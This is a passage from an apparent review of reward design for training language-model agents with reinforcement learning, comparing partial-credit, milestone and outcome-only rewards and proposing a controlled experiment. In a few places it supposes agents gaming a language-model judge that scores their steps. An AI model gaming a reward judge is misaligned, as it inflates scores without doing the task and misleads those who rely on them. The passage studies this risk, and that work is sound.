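Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from the schedule, that larger ones do better with partial credit throughout, and that a reward for success alone is never the best choice. Most of the differences are too small to support these conclusions. With 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by two or three points, and the table gives only one score per setting. The attempts are also short (about nine tool calls in the examples the models first learned from), and all the rewards apply to the finished plan. Still, the 7B result is a warning that fading out a dense reward can do worse than never using one.

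Partial credit also lowered performance outside the task more than training on success alone did. The 7B model averaged 41.9% on seven sets of factual questions before reinforcement learning, 38.7% after training on success alone, and 36.7% after training on partial credit.

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), milestone rewards doubled the share of machine learning competitions in which a 30B model won a medal, from 13.6% with a sparse reward to 27.3%. With a 14B model, the share rose from 18.2% to 22.7%. The percentages correspond to 22 competitions, so the 30B model gained three medals and the 14B model gained one. The sparse reward was also unusually strict. Apart from correct format, it counted only a gold-level result, and a fairer baseline would have rewarded any medal.

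### A comparison that would settle it

The two strongest experiments have different limitations. Zhao and colleagues tested long tasks with a judge that an agent can game, but they ran each setting once. Ma and colleagues repeated their runs, but they used a progress check that is hard to game and tasks that their larger models mostly solve. Neither group varied task length while keeping the type of work the same.

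The task generators that Hu and colleagues built could supply that, since they can produce the same kind of task at several sizes. A developer could train one model on each size under each of three rewards. The first would reward only the outcome, with at least 32 attempts per task. The second would reward progress that a program checks after every turn. The third would use a language model's score for each turn, removed by a rule fixed before training begins. Each combination of size and reward would need perhaps five runs. A program not used for the step rewards should decide success.

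The settings should also use the same total compute. In the editing experiment, the step judge made three judgments for every ten turns, or 18 for a 60-turn attempt, and many of them included images. An agent rewarded only for outcomes should get extra attempts that use the same amount of compute as those judgments.

Step rewards are worth the risk on long tasks if their lead over outcome-only training grows with task length and outcome-only training doesn't catch up when it runs for longer. If it does catch up, step rewards save time but teach the agent nothing it couldn't have learned without them. It is also quite possible that rewards for progress checked by a program would keep their lead while rewards based on a judge's scores lost theirs to gaming. Step rewards would then be worth using on long tasks only where a program can measure progress.
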